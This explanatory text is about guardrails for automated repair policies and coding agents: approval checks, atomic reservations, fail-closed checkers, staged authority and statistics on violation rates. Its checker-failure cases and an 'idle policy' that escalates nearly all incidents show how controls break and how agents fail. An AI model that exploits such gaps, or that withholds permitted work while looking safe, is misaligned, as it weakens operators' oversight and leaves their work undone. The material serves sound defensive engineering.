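Santos-Grueiro requires a single approval to meet every condition at the moment a change takes effect, because checking each condition separately can fail even at that moment. Suppose an engineer approves a change to version 7 of the shop's payment settings. Somebody then updates the settings to version 8, and the engineer approves the change for version 8 but later withdraws that approval. If a checker tests separately for an approval that is still valid and an approval that names the current version, the version 7 approval passes the first test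 and the withdrawn approval passes the second. The checker then lets the change through, although no valid approval covers version 8.

In one test, coding agents fixed bugs and published the results, but the owner withdrew permission for the production release before they finished. A check of the software's version alone let all 12 releases through, while the full check blocked them all. In 11 of the 12 cases with the full check, the agent instead published to a staging system that it had separate permission to use. Santos-Grueiro's separate checker typically added less than a millisecond compared with a check written directly into the target.

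### Two agents and one limit

Shared limits fail in a similar way. F₃ allows two disruptive actions an hour. Suppose one has already run, and two agents are about to restart different services. Both read the count, find one action left, and restart their services. The shop has now had three disruptive actions in an hour, although each agent checked the rule correctly.

An early version of the HELIOS simulator had the same fault. Several services moving at once could each claim the same free space on a machine, because none of them had arrived yet. Ding and Wang fixed this by counting services in transit as if they had already arrived.

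The remedy is an atomic reservation, a check and an update that the database performs as one indivisible step. Let n be the number of disruptive actions started in the past hour and r the number of places reserved but not yet used. The operation is:

if n + r < 2, increase r by 1 and grant a reservation; otherwise refuse.

The first agent's request raises r from 0 to 1. The second agent's request arrives when n + r is already 2, so the database rejects it. When the first agent's restart begins, r falls by 1 and n rises by 1 in a single step, so no third agent can take the place in between.

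Reservations need an expiry time, because an agent may crash before using its reservation. The target must then refuse any action whose reservation has expired. Otherwise a slow agent could restart its service after another agent had taken the place. In Santos-Grueiro's design, each reservation covers one exact action, and the target uses it up in the same operation as the write. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether a restart ran, the place should stay counted for the full hour.

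The shop could avoid a shared counter by allowing each agent one action an hour. This is simpler, but an agent whose services need two restarts can't use the other's allowance. Separate limits also don't protect conditions that depend on both agents. If search runs as two copies, each agent could see that the other copy is healthy and restart a different one, taking search offline. To prevent this, an agent has to reserve a place on search itself before restarting a copy, with at most one copy down at a time.

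### When the checker fails

On 12 June 2025, a program that checks requests to Google Cloud crashed around the world. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the crash to a policy with blank fields, which spread to every region within seconds. The faulty code had never run during its gradual release, because only that kind of policy change could trigger it. Customers' requests failed even where the services behind the checker were working. Engineers finished switching off the faulty check within 40 minutes, but full recovery in one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

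Google promised to make the checker fail open, which means letting requests through when a check can't run. This makes sense for customer traffic, since most requests are harmless and blocking all of them would cause an outage. For a repair policy's disruptive actions, blocking is the safer default. If the shop's checker stops, the policy should be able to read data, wait and escalate, but not restart anything. Engineers need a separate way to make urgent repairs, with its own log. The policy must not have access to it, or the policy could do more when the checker fails than when it works.

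A checker can also fail while it still appears to work. AWS had designed its support site to skip an account check if the system behind the check didn't respond. During the DynamoDB outage, that system returned invalid answers, so the site didn't skip the check and locked out legitimate users. The shop should treat a late, incomplete or malformed answer as a failure. To catch answers that are well formed but wrong, it can send two test requests every minute, one that the checker must approve and one that it must refuse.

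Limiting how much anyone can do based on a wrong answer reduces the damage it causes. In the same outage, faulty health checks removed working load balancers from service, leaving some applications with too little capacity. AWS responded by adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

The rules also need the same care as other software. For their own service, Perot and Schulman recommend tests that confirm which constraints apply to which requests, gradual releases of new rules, separate copies of the service, and an emergency switch. The checker should keep working when the systems it protects fail. If the shop's checker stored its restart counts in the orders database, a fault in that database would stop the checker and block the policy's repairs to every other service.

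## Testing the limits and granting authority in stages

A repair policy should gain authority gradually, because each successive kind of test exposes more of the real system to the policy's mistakes. The tests that expose the least come first and should catch most of the errors. The shop could use the following order.

| Step | What the operator must see before moving on | What sends the policy back |
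|---|---|---|
| 1. Unit-test each rule | The checker gives the expected answer in every test case | Any wrong answer |
| 2. Replay past incidents | The checker stops every forbidden proposal, and engineers find the rest sensible | A forbidden proposal passes, or a permitted one would have made the incident worse |
| 3. Inject faults into a test copy | Repairs work about as often as the runbook's, and refusal, undo and escalation all work | A repair breaks a rule, or an undo fails |
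| 4. Run in shadow mode | Few attempted violations, and no more escalations than the engineers can answer | The checker would have let a forbidden action through |
| 5. Allow reversible actions on low-tier services | Success at least equal to the runbook's on the same services | One executed violation, or more harm than the agreed limit |
| 6. Widen by action and by service | The same results for each new combination | The same failures, which return the policy to its last safe scope |

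Unit tests can cover the shop's rules completely. The answers depend on the type of action (five), the minute of the week (10,080), two labels, whether an approval exists, and whether the recent count is zero, one or at least two. A program can try all of the roughly 1.2 million combinations. Someone who didn't write the formulas should write the expected answers. If the person who wrote the formulas forgot that rollbacks also interrupt customers, tests by the same person will probably have the same gap.

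In a replay, a program gives the policy the recorded state of a past incident and notes its first proposal. Later proposals are less informative, because the record shows what happened after the engineer's action, not the policy's. The replay should use incidents that were not in the policy's training data.

Fault injection should target the safety mechanisms as well as the services. The operator can stop the checker, leave an escalation unanswered, or pause an approved action until its approval expires. The DynamoDB outage began when a delayed program acted on an outdated check, and pausing an approved action reproduces that situation safely.

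### Shadow mode and the first live actions

In shadow mode, the policy runs on live data, and the system records its proposals without executing them. The policy's account should have no permission to change anything, so that a configuration mistake can't cause a proposal to be executed. The proposals still go through the whole guardrail layer, which withholds only the final command.

This is the first test with real traffic and real labels, but it doesn't show whether the proposed repairs would have worked. If the policy proposes restarting the search service and an engineer rolls the service back instead, nobody learns what the restart would have done. Agreement with the engineers is a useful substitute for that missing result only if they decide before they see the proposal.

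Shadow mode can also distort the counts. Suppose search hangs at 03:10, an engineer fixes it at 03:24, and the policy decides once a minute. Its proposals don't take effect, so it may propose the same restart 14 times. The operator should count one proposal per incident and add it to the hourly count for F₃ as if the proposed action had run.

The first live actions should be easy to reverse and affect services that customers hardly notice. In the shop, the policy might start by scaling down or rolling back the program that compiles the accountants' reports, while engineers are at work. Restarts can follow once somebody has confirmed that they won't erase anything important from the program's memory.

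After that, the operator adds one action or one group of services at a time. Thirty successful restarts of internal programs are weak evidence about restarting search, which has more users and more dependencies. F₂ applies to the four critical services at every stage, so actions on the payments service still require approval in the last one.

Software can manage some of these transitions. Qiu, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *AWARE*, describe a system that moves a learned Kubernetes autoscaler through three stages:

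1. Standard rule-based autoscalers control the service, and the policy learns from the records.
2. Once the average reward reaches a threshold, the policy takes control and keeps learning.
3. Once its reward is high and steady enough, the policy stops learning and runs as it is. If the reward later drops or becomes erratic, it returns to stage 2.

An operator who copies this design should check which controller's rewards are compared with the first threshold. The policy doesn't act in stage 1, so the recorded rewards come from the rule-based autoscalers. Qiu and colleagues set the threshold at 130, about what those autoscalers earned, and found that stage 1 never ended when the threshold was higher. This suggests the threshold tested the autoscalers and didn't show whether the policy was ready.

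Returning to stage 2 also leaves a poorly performing policy in control while it retrains, unless the operator chooses the rule-based fallback. For repairs, control should go back to the runbook or an engineer. It also helps to set a stricter threshold for promotion than for demotion. When Qiu and colleagues set the tolerance for lost reward too tightly, the policy retrained constantly and never settled into stage 3.

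### Measures that catch an idle policy

A single score can't show whether a policy is both safe and useful. The shop needs at least these six measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Attempted violations | Proposals that break a rule, divided by all proposals |
| Executed violations | Actions that ran and broke a rule, divided by all disruptive actions that ran |
| Wrongly blocked actions | Permitted proposals that the checker refused, divided by all permitted proposals |
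| Escalation rate | Incidents handed to a person, divided by all incidents |
| Harm from delay | Minutes between a proposal and the eventual repair, times orders lost per minute |
| Task success | Incidents the policy resolved without help, divided by all incidents, with and without the rules |

The number of violations a policy attempts measures the policy alone, while the number executed also depends on its guardrails. If a mask removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses, the number of attempts is always zero, but the operator can still record which action the policy would have chosen without the mask.

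A block is wrong when the checker refuses an action that the rules allow, perhaps because a label is out of date. If the checker applied a rule correctly but the engineers regret the result, the rule needs changing. Counting both cases as wrong blocks would hide whether the problem is in the rule or in how it was applied.

Some of the harm attributed to a delay would have occurred even with an immediate repair, because the repair itself takes time. To find how much harm a refusal added, the operator has to subtract the losses expected from acting at once. That estimate is uncertain because the refused action never ran.

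Running the policy without rules is acceptable only in a simulator or test copy. If it resolves 70% of injected faults without the rules and 55% with them, the rules reduce the automatic repair rate by 15 percentage points. The test should include bad conditions, since the HELIOS guardrails seemed to have only drawbacks until the risk of losing machines rose tenfold.

Suppose two policies each handle 200 invented incidents in the test copy:

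| | Active policy | Idle policy |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs run | 120 | 4 |
| Incidents resolved by the policy | 96 | 3 |
| Incidents escalated | 70 | 190 |
| Incidents left waiting | 10 | 6 |
| Executed violations | 1 | 0 |

The idle policy committed no violations, but it resolved only 1.5% of the incidents, compared with 48% for the active policy, and sent nearly all the work to engineers. Its record is also weak evidence of safety because it made only four repairs. A policy that broke a rule in half its repairs would still have about a 6% chance of showing no violations in four. The active policy committed one violation in 120 repairs, which puts its violation rate below about 4% at 95% confidence. A rate of 4% would still be far too high for live use, so neither policy is ready.

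### What a clean record can show

If each action breaks a rule with probability p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit, which is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n approximation for more than 30 trials. They reminded surgeons that a complication can still happen after a series of operations without one.

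For 1,000 trials without a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate is 0.3%. At that rate, a policy that takes 50 actions a day, or 350 a week, would produce about one violation a week. The true rate may be much lower, but 1,000 clean trials can't establish that.

The same formula shows how many trials a stricter target requires. Supporting a limit of one violation a year at 50 actions a day requires 54,750 trials without a violation, equal to three years of actions. If one violation occurs in 1,000 trials, the upper limit rises to about 0.47%, and getting back to 0.3% requires about 1,600 trials in total, with no further violations. If engineers fix the policy after that violation, trials of the old version no longer count directly towards the new one.

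The trials also have to be independent. Replaying 20 incidents 50 times each produces 1,000 results, but if the policy responds the same way every time, there are only 20 separate trials, and the upper limit is about 14%.

The trials must also be representative. If only 10 of the 1,000 trials involve a critical service, the upper limit for critical services is about 26%, because it is calculated from those 10 alone. The operator should therefore report the number of trials for each kind of action and service.

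An upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the limit in later calculations to be conservative can backfire. Suppose the shop tests each of its 40 services 25 times without a violation. The limit for each service is about 11%, so adding the limits predicts 4.5 violations if the policy acts once on every service. Pooling all 1,000 trials gives an upper limit of 0.12 violations, provided the services carry similar risks. An operator who planned around 4.5 violations might keep people doing work that the policy would do more safely.

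Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the trial results with what is already known, expressed as a prior, which is a probability distribution for the violation rate before the test. The choice of prior matters when the trials produce no violations. After 1,000 clean trials, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give average rates of 0.10% and 0.05%. Good evidence about the system can narrow the estimate. If a program has checked all 1.2 million combinations of the shop's rules, most of the remaining risk comes from wrong inputs or actions that bypass the checker.

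### Deliberate tests for rare states

Random trials seldom test the moments when a time rule is most likely to fail. The two minutes around 09:00 on weekdays make up about 0.1% of the week, so about one in 1,000 trials run at random times would fall in them. The hour after the clocks go forward comes once a year, so there is an 89% chance that all 1,000 trials would miss it. Gradual release has the same weakness, which is why the fault in Google's request checker went unnoticed until June 2025.

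The operator has to create these states on purpose. For the shop in Berlin, the list might include:

| Test | Correct result | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Restart search at 08:59:59 and again at 09:00:00 on a Tuesday, in separate runs | Allow the first, refuse the second | The rule starts a minute late |
| Approve a search restart at 08:59:59, but deliver it at 09:00:01 | Refuse | The target relies on an old check |
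| Restart search at 17:30 on Monday 26 October 2026, the day after the clocks go back | Refuse | The hours are still set for summer time |
| Run two restarts at 01:50 on the night the clocks go forward, then propose another at 03:10 | Refuse | The counter thinks 80 minutes have passed, but only 20 have |
| Mark search as critical while a rollback is waiting to run | Refuse without approval | The checker keeps the old label |
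| Rename payments, so that its label disappears | Refuse without approval | A missing label counts as "not critical" |
| Remove the clock | Refuse all disruptive actions, but allow waiting and escalating | The program falls back to a default time |

The last mistake is easy to make because many programs count time from midnight UTC on 1 January 1970. If the clock fails and the program receives a zero, F₁ converts it to 01:00 on a Thursday in Berlin and allows a restart in the middle of the working day.

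A restart that begins at 08:59:59 can still interrupt search after 09:00. To prevent this, F₁ would have to include the length of the restart, as the migration limit does. These tests don't belong among the 1,000 representative trials because the operator chose them for being unusual. A single failure is enough reason to correct the rule.

### Whether learning earns its place

This testing takes more work for a learned policy than for a fixed rule, so the operator should first find out whether learning is worth the extra effort. Benzon's data-pipeline agent, for example, did no better with a learned policy than with an equivalent hand-written one. The comparison has to use a properly tuned rule.

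In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for autoscaling in a simulator called RLScale-Bench. They trained six reinforcement learning algorithms, each with five random seeds, and tested them on six traffic patterns. All six algorithms had the same network size, reward and number of training steps (50,000). The simulator's settings came from measurements on a small real cluster.

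The rule-based autoscaler targets 70% processor use. It multiplies the current number of replicas by current processor use, divides by 70 and rounds up, so four replicas at 90% become six. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report that it had the lowest cost on all six patterns, but this excludes a learned policy trained with an algorithm called DDPG, which was cheaper but missed the service targets too often to be included.

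The table gives results for the two hardest patterns, with cost relative to the rule. PPO and SAC are two of the other algorithms.

| | Irregular bursts: cost | Irregular bursts: violations | Sudden threefold spike: cost | Sudden threefold spike: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based autoscaler | 1.00 | 30.0 | 1.00 | 15.0 |
| PPO | 1.24 | 13.7 | 1.43 | 19.1 |
| SAC | 1.48 | 8.1 | 1.86 | 18.9 |
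| DDPG | 0.44 | 125.0 | 0.52 | 300.0 |

DDPG is a real example of an idle policy. It ran one replica regardless of traffic, which made it cheap but useless on most traffic patterns.

PPO cut violations by 54% on irregular bursts at 24% higher cost, which could be a good trade for a service whose failures are expensive. But the rule might also improve with the same extra spending. Lowering its target from 70% to about 56% would give it roughly 24% more replicas, but the study didn't test this.

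According to the abstract, the rule trails the best learned policies on the sudden spike too, but the results show fewer violations for the rule than for any of them. The paper also defines a violation as a bad step in a run of 240 steps, yet lists as many as 989 violations for one pattern. The ranking of the controllers is probably more reliable than the exact counts.

The study covers one service at a time in a simulator, and longer training might help the learned policies. *ScaleBench* (2026) is more realistic because it runs autoscalers as native parts of Kubernetes, so researchers can also compare how hard they are to install and integrate.

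Khilji and colleagues found that a weak comparator can account for most of a learned system's apparent advantage. Before testing three influential learned systems, they registered nine predictions that the learned system would deteriorate more than its non-learning comparator when monitoring data was delayed, the workload was less regular or observations were tampered with. Seven of the nine predictions failed, which at first seems to favour learning.

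Khilji and colleagues, however, first compared the learned autoscaler with the threshold rule packaged with the simulator. When data was 10 seconds old, that rule kept swinging between too few replicas and too many, and the learned autoscaler beat it by 965 cost units. They then substituted a controller built to the standard Kubernetes design, which ignores small deviations and waits five minutes before removing replicas. The learned autoscaler's advantage shrank to 23 units, and the standard controller won in the other three conditions.

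One system, a learned scheduler for data-processing jobs called Decima, did better, beating a stronger conventional scheduler in all four conditions. Its original paper reports a 21% improvement over tuned rules on a real cluster, but the released software doesn't include that comparison. Khilji and colleagues measured a 3% margin over the strongest comparator it does include. When the delay was a quarter as long as in the main test, however, a fixed division of machines beat Decima in 24 of 30 runs.

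In their attempt to reproduce the autoscaler, the policy cost 204 units when it kept learning during the test and 609 when they froze it. For staged release, this means operators have to test the policy in the form that will run. Test results for a learning policy would be irrelevant to a frozen copy, and vice versa.

### The case for learning in AWARE

The argument for learning is stronger when an operator has many services that keep changing, because a learned policy could adapt by itself. Qiu and colleagues point out that experts have to spend time tuning threshold rules separately for different services.

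Their first experiments show how slow and disruptive that adaptation can be. On a five-machine cluster, an earlier learned autoscaler produced about 56 times as many violations as the standard rules in its first 100 training episodes, and needed about 400 episodes to outperform them. Moving a trained policy to a different application cut its reward by 45.6% on average.

AWARE's staged start keeps the untrained policy from controlling anything, and a second network summarises how each application behaves so that the policy can reuse what it learned on similar ones. AWARE adapted to new applications 5.5 times faster than the earlier method. During training, it had 16.9 times fewer violations than a learned policy without the staged start.

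That last figure is a comparison with an unprotected learner, not with ordinary rules. The test after training is more relevant. Qiu and colleagues changed the load and the size of the requests, and AWARE had 3.1 times fewer violations than a learned policy that didn't retrain. They call that policy the second-best approach, which places it ahead of the rules they had tuned for each application. This is a better result for learning than RLScale-Bench found.

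The evidence for AWARE comes from a test cluster, although the paper's title refers to production cloud systems. The cluster had 11 machines and ran 1,000 synthetic applications, all assembled from the same 16 pieces of code typical of real workloads. The traffic followed records from Microsoft Azure. These conditions were more realistic than a simulator's, and the experiments ran for about 60 days. The experiments don't show how the policy would behave with paying customers, unfamiliar applications or rules about when it may act. Because the applications shared the same code, the 200 reserved for testing probably resembled the 800 used in training.

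### Safe learning on scheduling problems

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods designed to respect limits. It simulates industrial planning problems, such as scheduling compressor maintenance, running power generators and blending fuels. Most of these problems involve no randomness, so a conventional optimisation program can find the best plan that breaks no rule, and learned policies can be compared with that plan.

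They tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, and their main results cover eight problems. They counted a problem as reasonably solved if an algorithm came within 35% of the best possible reward and kept its total violation cost below 25. At least one algorithm did this for each of five problems: inventory, two versions of maintenance, power generation and energy storage. None did it for fuel blending or for either of two versions of a chemical production schedule.

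Even "reasonably solved" allows some violations, so it is a lower standard than a hard rule. The strongest algorithm overall combines the two techniques described earlier for violation budgets, a trust region and an adaptive multiplier. It kept violations under the limit in five of the eight problems and reasonably solved three.

Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the failures to the structure of the constraints. In a production schedule, a small change in one batch can make a machine unavailable for the next task, so a nearly perfect plan becomes impossible. Learning algorithms improve a policy through many small adjustments, and these abrupt changes give them misleading signals. The damage may also appear several steps later, making it hard to tell which action caused it.

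The shop's policy has only five actions, and a mask can enforce its three rules directly. More of these difficulties would arise if the policy had to plan a night of migrations, each of which must finish before the next begins. For a problem like that with known durations, the operator should try a conventional scheduler first.

The benchmark also shows why training results can't replace a separate test. In both maintenance tasks, two algorithms' violation costs in the evaluation differed from those at the end of training by more than 100 and by more than 30%.

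### What to watch after release

Test results apply only to the policy, rules and system that were tested, and all three change after release. A retrained policy or a new language model should go through replay and shadow mode before it gets the old version's authority. When an operator changes a rule, the unit tests need to run again, and shadow mode can show how the policy behaves under the new limit. If the change relaxes a rule, the newly permitted actions should start on low-tier services, as other new actions do.

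Attempted violations give the earliest warning of drift, which is a gradual change in the system or its workload that makes the policy's training less relevant. Guardrails can keep executed violations at zero while the policy proposes forbidden actions more and more often. If an operator normally sees seven attempts a week and attempts arise independently, chance alone would produce 14 or more in only about 1% of weeks, so 14 is a reasonable threshold for investigating. The operator should also compare the policy's success rate with the runbook's over the same period, because a fall in the policy's rate may only mean that incidents have become harder.

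Stale labels are harder to detect because the checker applies them correctly. For example, restarting the unlabelled currency conversion service would count as a permitted action, so none of the violation measures would change. The shop can look for such gaps by comparing labels with recent records of which services call which, and by reviewing every permitted action that customers noticed.

Authority should expire when the evidence supporting it gets old. If the policy hasn't rolled back a customer-facing service for six months, its last successful rollbacks may have involved software that no longer exists. The shop could then require approval for the next few rollbacks and restore the policy's authority if they go well.
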